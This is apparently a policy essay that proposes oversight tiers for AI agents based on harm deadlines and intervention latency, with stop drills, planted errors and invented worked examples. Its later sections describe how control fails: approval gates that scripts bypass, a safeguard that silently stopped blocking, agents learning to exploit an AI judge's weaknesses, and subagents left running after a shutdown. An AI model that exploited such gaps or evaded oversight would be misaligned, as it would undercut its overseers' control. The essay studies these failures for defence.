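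| Tier | When it applies | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | People can still undo the harm at the next scheduled review | Review finished work and reverse mistakes |
| Live supervision | A scheduled review would come too late, but someone watching could act before the harm deadline | Watch the agent and stop it if necessary |
| Approval beforehand | Even someone watching would be too late | Approve or reject each action |
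| Automatic limits or no deployment | Someone watching would be too late, and requests arrive faster than reviewers can properly read them | Set limits and handle exceptions, or keep the agent switched off |

An assessor would start at the top tier and stop at the first one whose condition the action meets. For periodic review and live supervision, the interval between checks plus the intervention latency must fit within the harm deadline.

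*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sorts actions into four classes: actions with no outside effect, actions that software can reverse automatically, actions that people can reverse only with effort or compensation, and irreversible actions. Periodic review suits the first two classes, while irreversible actions need approval or a limit. When people have to do the reversing, the assessor should count the time it takes them as part of the latency. If a company needs three days of phone calls to retrieve a payment but the money is gone after two, the payment is irreversible in practice.

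A fixed list of actions that need approval would be simpler than tiers based on time. Surapani and colleagues would require the owner's fresh approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments, and would let low-risk reads go ahead as long as they are logged. But such a list would require the same approval for a €5 payment that the bank can recall as for a €5 million payment that it can't.

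### Limits that other fields already use

Several safety-critical jobs have published limits on how fast or how long a person may check things. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) reports that US laboratory staff who examine Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer may screen at most 100 slides by hand in no less than eight hours, or 4.8 minutes per slide. New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) currently allows 80 slides, or six minutes each, although the state proposed changes in August 2026. EU rules instead limit continuous checking. Airport staff should normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes before spending at least ten minutes away from them, according to the text quoted by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security.

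The time between checks can depend on speed, as it does for the alerter on many US locomotives, which sounds an alarm if the driver has not touched the controls for a certain time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), that time in seconds is 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. It is 80 seconds at 30 miles an hour and 40 seconds at 60, so the train covers about two-thirds of a mile between checks at either speed. A similar rule for an invoice agent might allow 40 payments per check, which would mean a check every hour at 40 payments an hour and every six minutes at 400.

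Lifeguards have separate time limits for checking and responding. *An Investigation of the 10:20 Protection Rule for Detecting Aquatic Hazards* (Smith, Obine and colleagues, 2025) examines the rule that a lifeguard scans the whole zone every 10 seconds and must be able to reach a swimmer within another 20.

Such precise numbers can be based on little evidence. Gutierrez attributes the 100-slide limit to expert consensus. In an interview for *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty says the original numbers had no scientific backing. Later data from 102 screeners showed a median time of about 4.8 minutes for a full manual review. The limit is therefore realistic for a typical slide, but may be too high for slides that take longer.

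For AI agents, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, derive a limit from reliability. If each step is right with probability p as long as all earlier steps were right, then n steps in a row are all right with probability pⁿ. The longest run that meets a target τ is

ln τ / ln p

rounded down. With steps that are right 95% of the time, an agent can take 13 steps and still have at least an even chance of no mistakes. A target of 90% would allow only two.

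The checks also depend on reviewers correcting the errors that reach them. Li and colleagues calculate that if reviewers correct 99% of those errors, a 100-step task with a check every 13 steps has at most a 3.8% chance that any check leaves an error in place. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 39% of silent defects. At that rate, the same formula would give an upper limit of 94%.

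### Stop drills and planted errors

A company applying for a tier would have to support its numbers with measurements.

| Evidence | Periodic review | Live supervision | Approval beforehand | Automatic limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured latency | Time to find and reverse a bad batch | Slowest time from fault to stop | Time to reject a request, with the action blocked throughout | Time for the limit to take effect |
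| Longest unsupervised run | Longest gap between reviews, including holidays | Longest time a supervisor looked away | Longest run between approvals | Longest run before a forced pause |
| Decisions per check | Largest batch | Most decisions between two looks | One, or the number in each bundle | Most decisions the limit allows |
| Seconds per review | Reading time per item | Reading time per item at peak load | Shortest and typical approval times at peak load | Reading time for exceptions |
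| Unannounced stop drill | Restore a damaged batch | Stop a fault late in a shift | Reject a planted request, including when part of the gate is broken | Trip the limit, including when the monitor has failed |

Hospitals already run drills of this kind. For *Inhospital cardiac arrest*, researchers simulated 36 cardiac arrests without warning staff and timed each step of the response. Staff typically took 37 seconds to diagnose the arrest, 144 seconds to call the cardiac arrest team and 221 seconds to give the first shock. A children's hospital in Riyadh holds drills two or three times a month at random times and places and announces them as real emergencies, according to *The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice*.

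As with planted errors, about 30 successful drills in a row would show only that supervisors probably fail less than 10% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300. Drills can therefore reveal slow responses quickly, but they cannot show that supervisors are as reliable as the most dangerous systems require.

A drill for AI agents should also test what happens after the agent is stopped. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sketches such a drill for a fictional robot maker that uses a coding agent. The company would trigger a real alarm, time the agent's suspension, and check that all the agent's suspect code had been removed from the company's products. It would also record how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong.

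The approval gate itself may be faulty. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes testing her own approval queue, which was supposed to hold certain actions for a person. When components were missing, scripts could bypass it. An ordinary drill would not reveal this, so testers should also disable parts of the gate in an isolated copy of the system.

Airports measure how well baggage screeners catch threats by planting fake ones. Software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, tells screeners when they have found one, and records how many they miss. At many airports, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they can return. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught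 88% of the images on average. But the screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. If they caught all of those, they caught only 82% of the realistic ones.

Planted errors can also make reviewers more alert, though perhaps only to similar errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T that appeared in only a tenth of the pictures. The students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added pictures that contained one and told them afterwards where it was. In a second experiment with two targets, people improved mainly at finding the one the researchers planted more often.

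A company that plants only billing errors may therefore train its reviewers to overlook leaks of private data. It should vary the errors and report the catch rate for each kind. Someone outside the company should choose the errors, since *R-BED* gives no credit for self-measured oversight when the stakes are high.

### Three agents

The numbers below are invented. The database column covers only commands that delete data or change its structure.

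| | Code in a sandbox | Invoices | Invoices, ten times as fast | Live database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential decisions per hour | 20 edits | 40 payments | 400 payments | 6 commands |
| Harm deadline | 30 days | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Slowest intervention | 1 hour | 20 minutes | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Interval between checks | 8 hours | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | None: a check before each command |
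| Decisions per check | 160 | About 3 | About 33 | 1 |
| Time per decision reviewed | 22 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Review time per hour of running | 7.5 minutes | 20 minutes | 200 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Tier | Periodic review | Live supervision | Automatic limits | Approval beforehand |

The coding agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the company's software with no internet access. The company keeps the original for 30 days, so a daily review is soon enough. Releasing the code to customers is a separate action that would need approval. If the agent worked ten times as fast, its tier would stay the same, but the reviewer would have ten hours of reading a day, so most of the code would have to wait for release.

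The clerk who supervises the invoice agent checks it every five minutes and needs at most 20 minutes to find a fault, stop the agent and recall the money. The whole process therefore takes at most 25 minutes, just within the bank's 30-minute limit. If the agent works ten times as fast, the clerk needs almost 17 minutes to read each batch instead of less than two. The slowest intervention then takes 35 minutes, which exceeds the limit, so live supervision no longer works.

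Approving every payment in advance would take 200 minutes of reading per hour, which would require four clerks. With only one clerk, the company needs automatic limits. For example, the agent could pay only established accounts, up to a fixed hourly total, and refer other payments to the clerk. If 5% of payments go to new or changed accounts, the clerk has 20 to review each hour, which takes ten minutes. The tier therefore depends on staffing as well as speed. An agent whose payments can all be approved in advance during the day may need automatic limits at night, when fewer clerks are working.

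The database agent runs 600 commands an hour, but only six delete data or change its structure. A deletion takes ten seconds, which is too fast for anyone to stop it, so a person has to approve it first. The other 594 commands are either reads or small edits that the company can reverse for a week, so periodic review is enough.

If the company also kept deleted data for a week, it could move deletions to periodic review. This would protect the data but not the customers who could not use the service until someone restored the data. If such an outage could do serious harm, deletions should still need approval.

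### Companies could change what they count

A company could lower its reported decision count by treating a file of 200 payments as one decision. The count of Pap smears became similarly open to interpretation after 2003, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a device that directs screeners to suspicious areas of a slide. The FDA set the limit for the device at 200 slides a day, but Paxton reports that inspectors from different organisations then counted slides differently for years. In 2010 the FDA decided to count a partial review as half a slide, a full review as one, and both together as one and a half.

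Counting some slides as half made sense because a partial look takes less time, but a screener can now examine 200 slides and report 100. Moriarty also warns that laboratories may treat the limit as a quota. The law requires a limit for each screener based on performance, but a laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed estimated that at least 95% of screeners had the maximum limit.

Regulators can make such changes harder by counting effects outside the system, such as euros paid, records changed or people contacted. They can also use running totals, so that splitting a large payment into small ones gains nothing. For code, Barrett and colleagues propose analysing an agent's whole history of changes, and testing that analysis with harmful code split across two to five separate changes. They note that this control has no standard precedent, so nobody yet knows what detection rate to expect.

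Even a clear count helps only if someone checks it. The inspector had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own staff exceeding the limit, partly because the paper forms made the totals hard to calculate. Software can log every action and calculate the totals automatically. But an agent that gives advice may have no good unit to count, so a time-based tier would be a poor guide to its risk.

### A reviewer can be on time and still be wrong

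Reviewers can't spot some mistakes however long they look. Li and colleagues give the example of an academic reference, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a reviewer has to search for the paper to find out. They cite a finding that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that did not exist.

The same applies to the invoice clerk. Thirty seconds is enough to compare an invoice with a payment, but not to phone a supplier about a changed bank account. The evidence for a tier should therefore cover what reviewers can consult, and their review times should include the time spent consulting it. A compulsory minimum time would not be enough. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets.

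An assessor can also test understanding directly. Barrett and colleagues would ask decision-makers to explain the system, reason about it, predict its behaviour, challenge the case for its safety and revise their view when the evidence changes. They have designed these tests but not yet tried them on anyone. Jarmak proposes a smaller test, in which reviewers predict what an action will affect and say how to reverse it before they see the answer.

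Planting errors is probably the best reply to this objection, because it tests whether reviewers catch mistakes rather than whether they seem to understand. But it can't test them on kinds of error that nobody has thought of. If an unfamiliar error could do irreversible harm, the company should restrict what the agent can do, even if reviewers score well on the test.

### Waiting costs money, and rivals may not wait

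*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that too much oversight causes approval fatigue and removes part of the benefit of delegating work. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that the burden of oversight can defeat the purpose of using agents.

Tiers reduce this delay by requiring approval only for the actions that need it, which in the database example is one command in a hundred. Even so, an hour's work with six approvals would take two hours if the agent stopped completely for ten minutes each time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests software that works out which planned steps depend on the action awaiting approval and continues with the others. If only a fifth of the work had to wait, the delay would fall from 60 minutes to about 12.

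A company may still lose customers to a rival that skips the approvals. A rule that covers both companies solves this problem. When Paxton wrote, California limited screeners to 80 slides a day, including those at laboratories elsewhere that screened slides from California. A government could similarly apply its tiers to every agent that acts within its territory, wherever the developer is based.

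This doesn't help when the rivals are armed forces, which have no common regulator. If a country believes that an enemy's weapons will fire without waiting for approval, it will feel pressure to let its own weapons do the same, however it designs its approvals. Only an agreement that both sides can verify might remove that pressure.

### Who checks an automated monitor?

Software can check actions much faster than people, and Anthropic's automated checker caught far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. A company might therefore argue that its agent belongs in a less demanding tier if an automated monitor checks it.

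A monitor that can block actions works like any other automatic limit and could count as one. It should not count as a human overseer, and it should have to pass tests that an outsider designed using planted faults. A monitor that only raises alerts shortens the time to notice a fault, but someone still has to understand the fault and stop it.

Some evidence suggests that people and monitors work well together. Jarmak cites a study by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only selected cases improved detection by about 15% over having them oversee everything. That study tested covert misbehaviour in an artificial setting and allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless actions. At that rate, a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms, which would take about 83 hours to read at 30 seconds each.

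Using a second monitor to check the first helps less when both tend to miss the same faults. If each misses 10% of faults independently, 1% get past both. If the second misses half of the faults the first misses, 5% do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an AI judge may make the same errors as the system it evaluates, and that agents trained on the judge's scores may learn to exploit its weaknesses. *R-BED* therefore treats two controls as possibly linked until a test with both impaired shows otherwise.

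Li and colleagues prove a stricter limit. If a correct run and a faulty run leave identical records, no number of monitors reading only those records can tell them apart. The monitors need outside information, such as the bank's own list of payments.

People can check a monitor without repeating all its work by planting faults, rereading a sample of what it approved, and comparing its records with outside sources. The agent should also pause if the monitor stops responding. Jarmak describes a safeguard that silently stopped blocking changes because a program it needed was missing. These measures are not enough to stop an irreversible action that looks harmless to both the monitor and the people who test it. A good monitor is therefore worth adding to human approval, but it is a weak reason to stop requiring approval for the most dangerous actions.

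### Many agents can fail together

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of its invoice agent, each with a limit of €20,000 an hour. If a faulty update affects all of them, they can misdirect €4 million an hour without any copy exceeding its limit. The company should therefore rate the group as well as each agent, with a shared limit on the total. It could also install updates on a few copies first and wait for a review before updating the rest.

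A stop drill for a group of agents should end only when every agent has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how shutting down a supervising agent can leave the agents it launched running unseen. It recommends extending the shutdown signal to those agents, making agents expire after a set time, and capping how many can run at once.

Recovery can take much longer than the stop. If all 200 agents pause and one person needs ten minutes to inspect each, inspecting them all takes more than 33 hours. The company has to either know that its agents can safely stay paused for that long, or find the common fault and correct it once for all of them.

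These measures work when one organisation controls all the agents. They are not enough when thousands of companies run agents on the same AI model, because no company can limit or test the others' agents. The model's developer could cut off access for everyone, but this would also stop agents that were working properly, including some that are unsafe to interrupt.
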